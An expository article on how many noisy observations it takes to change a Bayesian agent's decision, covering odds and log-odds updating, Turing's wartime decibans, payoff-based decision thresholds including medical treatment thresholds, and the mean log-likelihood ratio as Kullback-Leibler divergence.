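# How many observations it takes to change a Bayesian agent's decision

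## How repeated observations move a belief

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision maker that assigns a probability to each hypothesis, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation, and takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Most observations are noisy. For example, a blood test sometimes comes back positive for a healthy patient. A single observation therefore tends to shift the agent's belief too little to change its action, and it takes several observations, mostly favouring the same hypothesis, to make a different action better.

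We can estimate how many observations it takes to change a Bayesian agent's decision. The problem arises in medical diagnosis, clinical trials and quality control. Part of the method comes from British codebreakers in the Second World War, who had to judge when the evidence for a guess about a cipher machine was strong enough to act on.

### The shop and its supplier

A shop buys from a supplier that is either good or bad, and it puts the probability of "bad" at 10%. An inspector occasionally passes or fails the supplier. A bad supplier fails an inspection with probability 0.6 and a good one with probability 0.4, so each result is only weak evidence of which kind the supplier is.

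The shop can stay with this supplier or switch to another. Staying is worth 3 if the supplier is good and 0 if it is bad, while switching is worth 2 either way. At a 10% probability that the supplier is bad, staying is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, so the shop stays. It would switch if that probability reached 1/3. The reports are free and continue whichever supplier the shop uses, so a shop that has switched keeps learning about the supplier it left and can go back.

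### Bayes' rule in terms of odds

Suppose the first report is a fail. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the supplier is bad, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

P(bad | fail) = P(fail | bad) × P(bad) / P(fail)

The denominator is the overall probability of a fail across both kinds of supplier, 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42. The new probability is 0.06 / 0.42 = 1/7, or about 14%.

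This works, but the denominator is a nuisance. It depends on the shop's current belief, so the shop would have to work it out afresh for every report. The way round it is to write the same rule for the rival hypothesis,

P(good | fail) = P(fail | good) × P(good) / P(fail)

and divide the first equation by the second. P(fail) appears in both and cancels:

P(bad | fail) / P(good | fail) = [P(fail | bad) / P(fail | good)] × [P(bad) / P(good)]

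The last bracket is the prior odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival before the observation. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The left-hand side is the posterior odds, the same ratio after the observation. The remaining factor is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. For a fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the posterior odds are 1.5 × 1/9 = 1/6. Odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of 1/7, as before.

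A head count gives the same answer without algebra. Imagine a thousand suppliers like this one, 100 of them bad and 900 good. On a first inspection 60 of the bad ones fail and so do 360 of the good ones. Strike out all those that passed, and what remains is 60 bad to 360 good, or 1 to 6. The mathematician Alan Turing, in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper that stayed secret for some seventy years, derived the rule by a count of this kind. Turing's example was a man who died in bed, and the question was whether heart failure had killed him. If one man in five dies of heart failure, and two thirds of those men die in bed against a quarter of the rest, the odds come to 2 to 3. ("My facts are no doubt hopelessly inaccurate", Turing added.)

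Unlike the ordinary form, the odds form separates the shop's earlier belief, which sets the prior odds, from its observations, which enter only through the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) says this ratio carries "the full import of the evidence" and gives a medical example. An HIV test comes back positive for 99% of infected patients and 5% of uninfected ones, so a positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 19.8. The same positive result raises the probability of infection to 69% for a patient from a group in which 10% carry the virus, but to only 2% for a patient from a group in which 0.1% do.

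A hypothesis's probability equals its odds divided by one plus its odds. This conversion assumes that the two hypotheses cover every possibility, which is true of the shop's supplier by construction but often false elsewhere. Turing considered three intercepted messages, all with the letter V in the 17th place and G in the 18th. He guessed that the prior probability of a fixed rule requiring those letters was 1 in 5,000,000. If the letters were random, each message had 1 chance in 676 of showing that pair, so each multiplied the odds on the rule by 676, and after three messages the odds were about 60 to 1 in favour. Turing called the argument "to some extent fallacious" because it allowed for only a permanent rule or pure chance. The pair might, for instance, have been fixed for that day alone or have stood for a common pair such as TH.

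### Six reports

A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.6, or 2/3. Where a fail multiplies the shop's odds by 1.5, a pass divides them by 1.5, and one of each leaves the odds where they were. After any number of reports,

odds = (1/9) × 1.5^(fails − passes)

Suppose the first six reports are fail, fail, pass, fail, fail, fail. The last column of the table gives the natural logarithm of the odds.

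| Report | Fails minus passes | Odds of "bad" | Probability of "bad" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | 1 to 9 | 10.0% | −2.197 |
| 1: fail | 1 | 1 to 6 | 14.3% | −1.792 |
| 2: fail | 2 | 1 to 4 | 20.0% | −1.386 |
| 3: pass | 1 | 1 to 6 | 14.3% | −1.792 |
| 4: fail | 2 | 1 to 4 | 20.0% | −1.386 |
| 5: fail | 3 | 3 to 8 | 27.3% | −0.981 |
| 6: fail | 4 | 9 to 16 | 36.0% | −0.575 |

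The third report, a pass, exactly cancels the second, a fail, and returns the shop to the probability it held after one report. The final probability depends on the surplus of fails over passes, not on the order or number of reports. A shop with 502 fails and 498 passes has a surplus of four, so it should put the probability that the supplier is bad at 36%, the same as a shop with five fails and one pass. A thousand reports would usually settle the question, because a bad supplier would produce about 600 fails and a good one about 400. A near tie is very unlikely from either, but it is about five times as probable from a bad supplier as from a good one (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06), and only this ratio matters to the update. The ratio is the same for five fails and one pass.

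Opposite observations cancel one for one in the shop example because the two error rates are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic also has an example in which they differ, where a coin is either fair or bent so that it lands heads three times in four. A head is 1.5 times as probable if the coin is bent, while a tail is twice as probable if the coin is fair. A tail therefore outweighs a head, and updating the belief requires both counts, not just the difference between them. After 72 heads in 100 tosses, the likelihood ratio is nearly 18,000 to 1 in favour of the bent coin. By the entry's figures, someone who initially thought a fair coin 100 times as plausible as a bent one would now think it less than a hundredth as plausible.

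### Log-odds, bits and decibans

In the table the probability rises by uneven steps: 4.3 percentage points for the first fail, 8.7 for the last. The log-odds change by 0.405 every time. A logarithm is an exponent, the power of some fixed base that yields a given number, and multiplying two powers of the same base adds their exponents: 100 × 1,000 is 10² × 10³, which is 10⁵. Taking logarithms of both sides of the odds form therefore gives a sum:

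log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Even odds have a logarithm of zero, and a hypothesis less likely than its rival has negative log-odds. The shop's log-odds start at −2.197. Each fail adds 0.405, the natural logarithm of 1.5, and each pass subtracts 0.405. The statistician I. J. Good used an older phrase, "weight of evidence", for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. He gave the rule in *Weight of Evidence* as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds".

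If one report adds a certain amount to the log-odds on average, then *n* reports add *n* times that amount on average, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This rule doesn't hold for the probability itself, because the same report changes it by different amounts depending on its current value.

The unit depends on the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms (base *e* ≈ 2.718) give nats. Base 2 gives bits, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. Decibans use base 10. Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, so one multiplies them by about 1.26, or roughly 5/4. One nat equals 1.44 bits or 4.34 decibans. A failed inspection adds 0.405 nats, 0.585 bits or 1.76 decibans, and the shop starts at −2.197 nats, −3.17 bits or −9.54 decibans. Any unit works as long as the prior and the evidence are both in it. Decibans suit mental arithmetic because, as Good pointed out, factors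 of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 are very close to 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 decibans.

Turing illustrated the method with two more facts about the man who died in bed. His father had died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Using more invented statistics, the death in bed adds 4.3 decibans in favor of heart failure, the father's death 3.8 and the bedroom's location 10, for a total of 18.1. The prior odds of 1 to 4 are about −6 decibans, so the result is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favor of heart failure.

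Turing needed such sums to break the German navy's Enigma machine. Its operators chose three wheels out of eight, which allowed 336 different orders, too many for the electromechanical machines at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, to test. According to Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, Turing devised a pencil-and-paper procedure that compared pairs of messages and scored their coincidences. When it went well, it identified the right-hand wheel, which left only 42 orders. The staff entered the scores on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, so they called the procedure Banburismus and the unit of evidence the ban. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, judged a deciban or half-deciban to be about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can perceive. Good joined the section in May 1941 and soon proposed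 rounding scores to whole half-decibans instead of tenths of a deciban. Most entries then became single digits, and Zabell reports that this halved the time Banburismus took. The mathematics was not new. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had written of "weight of evidence" in 1878, and Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had published the odds formula in 1921. By Good's account, Turing replied "I suppose so" when told that the formula was essentially Bayes' theorem, and he seems to have worked it out alone.

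### Independent given each hypothesis

Multiplying by 1.5 for every fail is legitimate only if the reports are independent given each hypothesis. For the shop this means two things. If the supplier is bad, the probability of a fail is 0.6 at every inspection, whatever the earlier reports were. If the supplier is good, it is 0.4 at every inspection, again whatever came before. In symbols, for reports r₁ to rₙ,

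P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ | bad) = P(r₁ | bad) × P(r₂ | bad) × … × P(rₙ | bad)

and the same equation holds with "good" in place of "bad". Dividing one by the other gives a product of separate likelihood ratios, one for each report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a condition that is easy to overlook: the mere fact that someone has arranged a further inspection, before anyone knows its result, must not alter the probabilities of the other results.

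The shop's reports are independent given each hypothesis, but they are not independent overall. Before any report, the shop expects a fail with probability 0.42. After one fail, it thinks the supplier is a little more likely to be bad, so it expects another fail with probability 1/7 × 0.6 + 6/7 × 0.4, which is just under 0.43. One report helps predict the next because both depend on what kind of supplier this is. If the shop already knew the kind of supplier, one report would not help it predict another.

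The condition must hold for both suppliers. Suppose a good supplier's fails are scattered at random, while a bad supplier's come in runs because one worn machine spoils several deliveries in a row. The probability of two fails in succession is then 0.4 × 0.4 for the good supplier but more than 0.6 × 0.6 for the bad one, so the ratio for the pair is no longer 1.5 × 1.5. Bayes' rule still applies, but the second likelihood ratio must take the first report into account. A shop that keeps multiplying by 1.5 will misjudge the strength of its evidence. In practice, people often accept a small error of this kind. Turing scored the letters of a cipher one at a time as though they were independent, and wrote that this was "not quite correct, but is a useful approximation".

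### What the count depends on

With independent reports, the log-odds are a running total, and the shop switches when the total reaches a threshold. According to Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Turing pointed out that one could estimate in advance how many trials it would take to reach a given threshold. Turing did not work out the theory of how the total fluctuates before reaching it. The statistician Abraham Wald, who arrived at the method independently some years later, took that theory much further.

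The estimate requires three quantities. The first is the prior odds, which set the starting total and are 1 to 9 for the shop. The second is the threshold, the odds at which switching becomes the better action, which depends on the payoffs and not on the inspections. The third is the average amount that one report adds to the log-odds. Three messages were enough to overturn Turing's prior of 1 in 5,000,000 because each multiplied the odds by 676. The shop would need 49 more fails than passes to shift its log-odds as far, which would take many more than 49 inspections because even a bad supplier passes two in five.

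## Finding the probability at which the better action changes

The shop's threshold of 1/3 follows from its payoffs:

| | Supplier good | Supplier bad |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 3 | 0 |
| Switch | 2 | 2 |

If the supplier is bad, switching gains the shop 2, because it gets 2 instead of 0. Call this gain *B*. If the supplier is good, switching loses it 1, because it gets 2 instead of 3. Call this loss *C*. With *p* as the probability that the supplier is bad, switching changes the shop's average payoff by

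pB − (1 − p)C

and the shop should switch when this is positive. Rearranging puts the odds on one side:

p / (1 − p) > C / B

So the threshold odds are C/B, and converting odds to a probability gives

threshold probability = C / (B + C)

For the shop, the threshold odds are 1 to 2 and the threshold probability is 1/3. At 1/3, staying is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2, the same as switching.

The shop should therefore leave a supplier that it still thinks is probably good. Banks similarly refuse some card payments that are probably legitimate. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) supposes that refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and costs it $20 in annoyance if it is legitimate. Approving the payment loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment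 when the probability of fraud exceeds 3.8%, but a $50 payment only when it exceeds 23%.

The formula works only if B and C are both positive. If the other supplier were worth 3.5 either way, switching would be better even when the present supplier was good, and no inspection report could change the decision.

### The required likelihood ratio

The shop starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs odds of 1 to 2, so its reports must multiply the odds by

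required likelihood ratio = threshold odds / prior odds = (1/2) / (1/9) = 4.5

A surplus of three fails over passes multiplies the odds by 3.375, which is not enough to change the decision, while a surplus of four multiplies them by 5.06, which is. In the run of six reports above, the sixth report is therefore the first switch, the first observation after which the other action has the higher expected utility. In log-odds, the shop needs a shift of 1.504 nats, and each fail in the surplus adds 0.405. Dividing gives 3.7, which rounds up to a surplus of four because reports come in whole numbers.

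The required likelihood ratio depends on the prior and the payoffs only through the product of the prior odds and B/C. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) make the same point about automatic classifiers, for which the problem is unchanged as long as this product stays constant. Doubling either the shop's prior odds or its gain from leaving a bad supplier cuts the required likelihood ratio to 2.25.

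The next table keeps the shop's prior at 10% and varies the payoffs.

| B | C | Threshold probability | Required likelihood ratio | Surplus of fails needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 11% | 1.125 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 17% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 4.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 9 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 18 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 83% | 45 | 10 |

From the second row to the last, B/C falls by a factor of 25, but the surplus rises only from 2 to 10, because each extra fail multiplies the odds. Getting B/C wrong by a factor of two therefore changes the surplus by one or two fails, so rough payoffs are often good enough.

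A shop owner who cannot estimate the payoffs can instead start with the probability that the supplier is bad and use the formula to find how large B must be relative to C. If that probability is 10%, switching is better only if B is more than nine times C. The owner may be able to judge whether it is without knowing either figure.

### Changes to the payoffs that do not matter

Multiplying every payoff by 100 multiplies B and C by 100 and doesn't change the threshold, so the shop can count in pounds or pence. Adding the same amount to both payoffs in one column doesn't change the threshold either. Suppose a bad supplier has already sent out faulty stock, and the refunds will cost the shop 5 whatever it does now. Staying with a bad supplier is then worth −5 and switching away from it −3, so the difference is still 2. O’Brien, Gupta and Gray (2008), in *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification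 from Probability Estimates*, prove both rules for any number of hypotheses. With two actions and two hypotheses, the threshold therefore depends only on the ratio B/C.

Adding an amount to only one action changes the threshold. A fee of 0.5 for switching would raise C to 1.5, lower B to 1.5 and move the threshold to 1/2.

These rules help to distinguish accounting errors that change the decision from those that don't. Elkan criticises the costs published with a well-known dataset of German loan applicants: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the two correct decisions. The 1 is forgone profit, not money lost, so a bank that added up these costs would get its accounts wrong, but its lending decisions would still be right. Subtracting 1 from both costs for good customers gives 0 for refusing them and −1 (a profit) for lending to them,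 and under either set of figures the bank should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 1/6. Its decisions would go wrong if it counted the profit twice, as a cost of refusing and as a gain from lending, because C would then be 2 and the threshold 2/7.

### Three actions

Suppose the shop can also keep its supplier and check every delivery itself, which is worth 2.7 if the supplier is good and 1.5 if it is bad. At probability *p* of a bad supplier, the three actions are worth:

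- stay: 3 − 3p
- check: 2.7 − 1.2p
- switch: 2

Comparing the three actions in pairs gives three crossing points. Checking becomes better than staying at a probability of 1/6, switching becomes better than staying at 1/3, and switching becomes better than checking at 7/12. The crossing at 1/3 no longer matters, because checking is worth 2.3 there, more than either other action. The shop should stay below 1/6, check between 1/6 and 7/12, and switch above 7/12. From a prior of 10%, reaching these thresholds takes likelihood ratios of 1.8 and 12.6, or surpluses of two and seven fails.

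In *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making*, Edgell, McCabe and LaJoie drop one of the crossings between three medical treatments for the same reason. They also write that when only the probability of disease varies, the treatment with the lowest threshold is always preferable. This is false in the shop's case, where checking has a lower threshold than switching when each is compared with staying, but switching is the best action above 7/12.

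An extra action may never be the best one at any probability. If checking cost 0.4 more, it would be worth 2.3 with a good supplier and 1.1 with a bad one. At a probability of 1/3 it would be worth 1.9, less than the 2 that the shop could get by staying or switching. Since checking is not the best action under certainty either, and all the values follow straight lines, it cannot be best anywhere. Elkan's test discards an action if some other single action does at least as well under every hypothesis. That test would not discard checking, which beats switching when the supplier is good and beats staying when the supplier is bad. To rule checking out, the shop has to compare it with the best of the other actions at each probability.

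### Several hypotheses

With three hypotheses, no single probability marks the switch. Go back to two actions, and suppose that the supplier may also be mediocre, in which case staying is worth 1. Switching gains the shop 2 if the supplier is bad and 1 if it is mediocre, and loses it 1 if the supplier is good. The shop should switch when

2 × P(bad) + P(mediocre) > P(good)

If the shop has ruled out "mediocre", the boundary is at a 1/3 probability of "bad", as before. If it has ruled out "bad", the boundary is at a 1/2 probability of "mediocre". The full boundary is the straight line between these two points. O'Brien and colleagues draw beliefs about three hypotheses as a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one hypothesis, and every other point represents a mixture. The payoffs divide the triangle into regions with straight edges, one for each action that is best under some belief.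 More hypotheses add dimensions, but the boundaries stay flat.

A single required likelihood ratio is no longer enough to determine when the shop should switch, so the shop must update all three probabilities after each report and check which action is better. Suppose it starts with probabilities of 10% for bad, 20% for mediocre and 70% for good, and a mediocre supplier fails half its inspections. Two failed inspections in a row change the probabilities to 18.2%, 25.3% and 56.6%. Staying is now worth 3 × 0.566 + 0.253 = 1.95, so the shop switches, even though its probability for "bad" is well below 1/3.

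### The treatment threshold in medicine

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the formula into medicine in 1975. In their model, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease, and no further test is available. B is the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease, and C is the harm to one who does not. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list the model's simplifying assumptions, including that the patient has either this one illness or none and that an effective treatment exists. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added thresholds for deciding whether to order a test first.

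Treatments usually help the sick more than they harm the healthy, which puts most thresholds below 50%. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter from the US National Academies, suggests that the threshold for giving antibiotics for pneumonia may be under 10%. It also reports that many doctors would give anticoagulants, which prevent clotting, at a 5 to 10% chance of a clot in the lung if the patient was allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Those doctors act as if B were between 9 and 19 times C. The chapter adds that B and C must be in the same unit, whether dollars, years of life or a score for the patient's preferences.

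### Counting an outcome twice

B should be the gain from acting if the hypothesis is true. A shop that reduced B from 2 to 0.2 because only one supplier in ten is bad would count that 10% twice, once in the prior and once in the payoff. Its threshold would rise from 1/3 to 5/6, so the shop would wait for a surplus of ten fails instead of four.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe how this happens in medicine when the disease is itself the event that treatment should prevent. Their example uses a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in patients who had already had a clot in a vein or lung and had finished 6 or 12 months of treatment. Another clot formed in 7.1% of those on placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. The drug also caused bleeding in an extra 4.8% of patients. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the usual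 formula gives

threshold = 0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071) = 83%

Bleeding affects sick and healthy patients alike, so C is 0.048 and B + C is the whole reduction in clots. Doctors don't wait until another clot is 83% certain before prescribing. The denominator already includes the 7.1% risk of a new clot, so comparing the 83% with a patient's risk of a new clot counts that risk twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead treat the disease, a tendency to form clots, as certain, and solve for the risk of another clot at which treatment breaks even, which is 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9%. The trial's patients had a 7.1% risk, so treatment was worthwhile for them on average.

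The two answers are closely related, because 83% is 5.9% divided by 7.1%. The 83% figure is a correct threshold for the probability that a patient has the tendency to clot, which these patients certainly had. It is wrong only if read as a threshold for the probability of another clot.

### Mixing payoffs over different periods

All payoffs have to cover the same period, which matters when one of the costs is paid only once. Suppose the shop's payoffs are monthly and changing supplier costs a one-off 6. Subtracting 6 from the monthly payoff of 2 would make switching look worse than staying even with a bad supplier, so the shop would never switch. If the shop is choosing for a whole year, staying is worth 36 with a good supplier and 0 with a bad one, while switching is worth 24 − 6 = 18 either way. B and C are both 18, so the threshold is 1/2, and the shop needs a surplus of six fails. Over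 three months, the fee would cancel the entire gain from leaving a bad supplier. Over many years, the threshold would fall back towards 1/3.

One of Djulbegovic and colleagues' comparisons has a similar problem. As they vary how bad a patient considers a bleed, from as bad as a clot to 1/22 as bad, the threshold falls from 5.9% to 0.3%. They consider these thresholds consistent with clinical guidelines, which class a 3% risk of another clot as low, 15% as intermediate and 30% as high. But the guidelines' figures are five-year risks, while the trial measured bleeding over 6 to 12 months.

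### Why doctors' thresholds differ from calculated ones

Some of the widest gaps between stated and calculated thresholds are for treating tuberculosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the few studies that had estimated this threshold. In Rwanda, 28 health workers gave a threshold of 52.5%, while calculations gave 2.7% to 11.9%. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, 242 health workers gave 25%, while calculations gave 2.0% to 5.9%. A doctor whose threshold is 25% rather than 2.5% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio 13 times as large before treating.

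Misjudging the risks does not seem to be the main cause. Thresholds calculated from the health workers' own risk estimates were also low, at 2.8% in Rwanda and 2.9% in South Asia. The difference arises when people combine those estimates into a decision. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors give more weight to a death they cause by treating someone unnecessarily than to one they allow by withholding treatment. Adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the Rwandan threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below 52.5%, and slightly lowered the South Asian one. The review also mentions pressure on scarce resources, which the calculations leave out.

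Other researchers have built regret into the formula. In the simplest version, B becomes the regret a doctor expects to feel after failing to treat a sick patient, and C the regret after treating a healthy one. *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, a paper that Pauker co-wrote, mixes this intuitive response with the ordinary calculation:

threshold = C/(B + C) × [1 + γ/(2(1 − γ)) × (R_C − R_B)/C]

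R_B is the regret after failing to treat, R_C is the regret after treating unnecessarily, and γ is the weight on intuition, which ranges from 0 for pure calculation towards 1. A doctor who would regret missing a disease more than overtreating has a higher R_B than R_C, and so a lower threshold.

*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tested the three versions on 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, using six written cases of lung clots or leukaemia. With the probability of a lung clot fixed at 50%, 98% would treat in the base case, but only 39% would when the benefit was smaller relative to the harm. Across all the cases, the ordinary threshold matched 68% of decisions, the regret threshold 76% and the mixed one 85%. The comparison favours the regret models, though, because they used each participant's own stated regrets, while the ordinary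 threshold used the same published benefits and harms for everyone.

*Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* (Fujii and Osaki, 2018) adds a term for regret at choosing the worse action and rejoicing at choosing the better one. If these feelings grow in proportion to the difference in payoff, B and C rise by the same factor and the threshold stays at C/(B + C). If they grow faster than that, and B is larger than C, the threshold falls. In the paper's example, where B is 0.45 and C is 0.2, strong regret lowers the threshold from 31% to 20%. This effect cannot explain the tuberculosis results, where B is much larger than C but doctors' thresholds are too high. Explaining those results would require extra regret for harm caused by treatment, whatever the size of the harm.

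Some of the gap may come from how researchers ask. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a group of clinicians weighed the harms of treating and not treating drug-resistant tuberculosis. Their answers implied a threshold of 51%, but their decisions on written cases implied 36%. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger discrepancy over drugs to prevent clots in hospital patients. The calculated threshold was 0.3% counting health alone, or 1.0% if a year in full health is valued at $100,000. In a survey of 214 doctors, the median threshold for "high risk" was 5%, but in the records of 47,889 patients, the predicted risk at which half received the drugs was 1.25%. This was not a firm cut-off, since 61% of all patients received the drugs but only 26% had a predicted risk of at least 1.25%.

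## Measuring what one observation is worth on average

The shop's odds must grow by a factor of 4.5 before it should switch. To estimate how many reports that takes, the shop needs to know how much one report contributes on average. Suppose the supplier really is bad. Six reports in ten are then fails, which multiply the odds by 1.5, and four in ten are passes, which multiply them by 2/3. The obvious summary is the plain average of these factors:

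0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 1.167

Ten factors of 1.167 multiply to 4.67, so this average predicts a switch after about 10 reports. The right answer is 20.

The plain average fails because the factors multiply instead of adding. Ten reports from a bad supplier typically contain six fails and four passes. Two fails are left over after the passes have cancelled the other four, and the odds grow by 1.5² = 2.25, not 4.67. The constant factor that would give 2.25 after ten reports is its tenth root, 1.5^0.2 or 1.084. This is the geometric mean of the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the mean log-likelihood ratio:

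0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln(2/3) = 0.2 × ln 1.5 = 0.081

A report from a bad supplier therefore adds 0.081 nats to the log-odds on average. That is a fifth of what a fail adds, because a bad supplier produces on average 0.2 more fails than passes per report.

The figure of 1.167 is still correct as an average across many shops. If thousands of them each had a bad supplier, their average odds would grow by that factor with each report, but a few shops with unusually many fails would account for most of the growth. After 100 reports, the average factor is about 5 million, while a typical bad supplier, with 60 fails, gives a factor of 3,325. Most of the 5 million comes from suppliers with around 77 fails, and only about one bad supplier in 4,000 fails that often.

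### Why the logarithm is the thing to average

The same problem arises in gambling. Suppose a gambler knows that the supplier is bad and can bet on each inspection at odds that would be fair if the supplier were good. A £1 bet on "fail" returns £2.50 if the supplier fails, and a £1 bet on "pass" returns £1.67 if it passes. Betting everything on "fail" gives the highest average return, 0.6 × £2.50 = £1.50 for each pound, but the gambler loses everything the first time the supplier passes, and the chance of having any money left after ten inspections is 0.6%.

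Suppose the gambler instead puts 60% of the money on "fail" and 40% on "pass" every time. A fail multiplies the money by 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, and a pass multiplies it by 0.4 × 1.67 = 2/3. These are the likelihood ratios, so the gambler's money changes by the same factor as the shop's odds. The average return falls to 1.167, but no other fixed split makes the money grow faster in the long run. John Kelly worked out this rule for gamblers in 1956.

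Statisticians now build tests out of such bets. They call the payout of a bet against a hypothesis an e-value if the bet would at best break even on average when the hypothesis is true. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) warns against choosing the bet with the highest expected payout, because that bet usually has a substantial chance of paying nothing. The payout with the highest expected logarithm is the likelihood ratio, and *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) identifies that expected logarithm with the long-run growth rate in Kelly betting. This applies directly to the shop's problem because, according to *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024), maximising the expected logarithm at every step minimises the expected time to pass any threshold, apart from overshoot, the amount by which the last step carries the total past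 the threshold.

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) sets two requirements for ranking sources of evidence, and only a ranking by the average logarithm meets both. First, evidence already in hand should not change which of two further sources ranks higher. Second, if repeated use of the lower-ranked source is practically certain to pass every threshold eventually, repeated use of the higher-ranked one must be too. The geometric mean gives the same ranking because it increases with the average logarithm. The plain average does not, since it would rank the all-or-nothing bet on "fail" above the split one.

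### The average when the hypothesis is false

If the supplier is good, fails make up only 40% of the reports, and the plain average of the likelihood ratio is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1. This is no accident of the shop's numbers. To take the average, weight each outcome's likelihood ratio by its probability under "good":

Σ P(outcome | good) × P(outcome | bad) / P(outcome | good) = Σ P(outcome | bad) = 1

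The probability under "good" cancels, and the probabilities under "bad" add up to 1. The result holds for any two hypotheses, provided the same outcomes are possible under both. I. J. Good credits it to Turing, who noticed in 1940 or 1941 that the expected factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1, and adds that Wald found it independently. Good checks it on a die that is either fair or loaded to give a six one time in three. A six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and any other number multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is fair, the average factor is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5, which is 1. Anyone who has worked out likelihood ratios can use this sum to check them.

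An average of 1 doesn't mean that the shop learns nothing about a good supplier. Most reports lower the odds of "bad", while an occasional run of fails raises them a great deal, and the two balance in the plain average. The average logarithm is negative:

| | Supplier bad | Supplier good |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fail | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Plain average of the likelihood ratio | 1.167 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of the likelihood ratio | 1.084 | 0.922 |
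| Average of its logarithm, in nats | +0.081 | −0.081 |

After 100 reports on a good supplier, the shop's odds have typically shrunk by a factor of 3,325, but the average odds across many such shops are still 1 to 9.

Good also proves that the plain average under the true hypothesis equals the average of the squared likelihood ratio under the false one. For the shop, 0.4 × 2.25 + 0.6 × 0.444 is again 1.167. The excess over 1 is therefore the variance of the likelihood ratio when the supplier is good, which measures how widely the factors scatter, not how fast the odds grow.

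### Why the average is never negative when the hypothesis is true

Individual reports can mislead, but on average the evidence cannot favour the wrong hypothesis. The proof uses only the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only when x = 1. Suppose that the supplier is bad, and let x be the inverted likelihood ratio, P(outcome | good) / P(outcome | bad). By Turing's result with the hypotheses swapped, the average of x is 1, so the average of x − 1 is 0 and the average of ln x is at most 0. The log-likelihood ratio is −ln x, so its mean is at least 0. The mean is exactly 0 only if x is always 1, in which case every outcome is equally probable under both hypotheses and the observation is useless.

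Turing pointed this out to Good in 1941 with a different proof. The physicist J. Willard Gibbs had already used the inequality in statistical mechanics in 1902. According to Good, Turing calculated the expected weight of evidence to judge in advance how well Banburismus would work.

### The Kullback-Leibler divergence

Statisticians know the mean log-likelihood ratio as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true hypothesis P and a rival Q it is

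D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(outcome) × ln[P(outcome) / Q(outcome)]

The average weight of evidence per observation is also the average difference between two forecasters' scores. Suppose one forecaster gives every inspection a 60% chance of a fail and another gives it 40%. Each loses points equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, note that the weight of evidence between two hypotheses is the difference between two such scores. If the supplier is bad, the second forecaster loses on average 0.081 more points per inspection than the first.

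For a yes-or-no observation that comes out "yes" with probability *a* if the first hypothesis is true and *b* if the rival is true, the divergence is

D = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

The order of the hypotheses matters for most observations, because they are more informative in one direction than the other. The shop's value is 0.081 either way because its two error rates are equal. In the earlier example of the HIV test, *a* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.05. If the patient is infected, one test adds an average of 2.91 nats to the log-odds of infection. If the patient is not infected, it subtracts an average of 4.18 nats. The second figure is larger because a negative result divides the odds by 95, whereas a positive result multiplies them by only 19.8.

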